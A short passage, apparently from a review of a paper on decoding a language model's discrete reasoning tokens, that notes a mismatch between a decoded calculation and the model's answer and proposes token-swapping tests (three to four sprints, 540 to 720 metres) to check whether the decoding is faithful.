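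The lemon calculation does not lead to the model's answer, though the paper treats such errors as minor noise in the translation. Either the decoder mistranslated the tokens or the model found the answer in some other way. Swapping tokens could help show which. In the running problem, for example, replacing the tokens for three sprints with tokens for four should change the answer from 540 to 720 metres. The paper reports no such test, although easy swapping is one of the main advantages claimed for discrete states.
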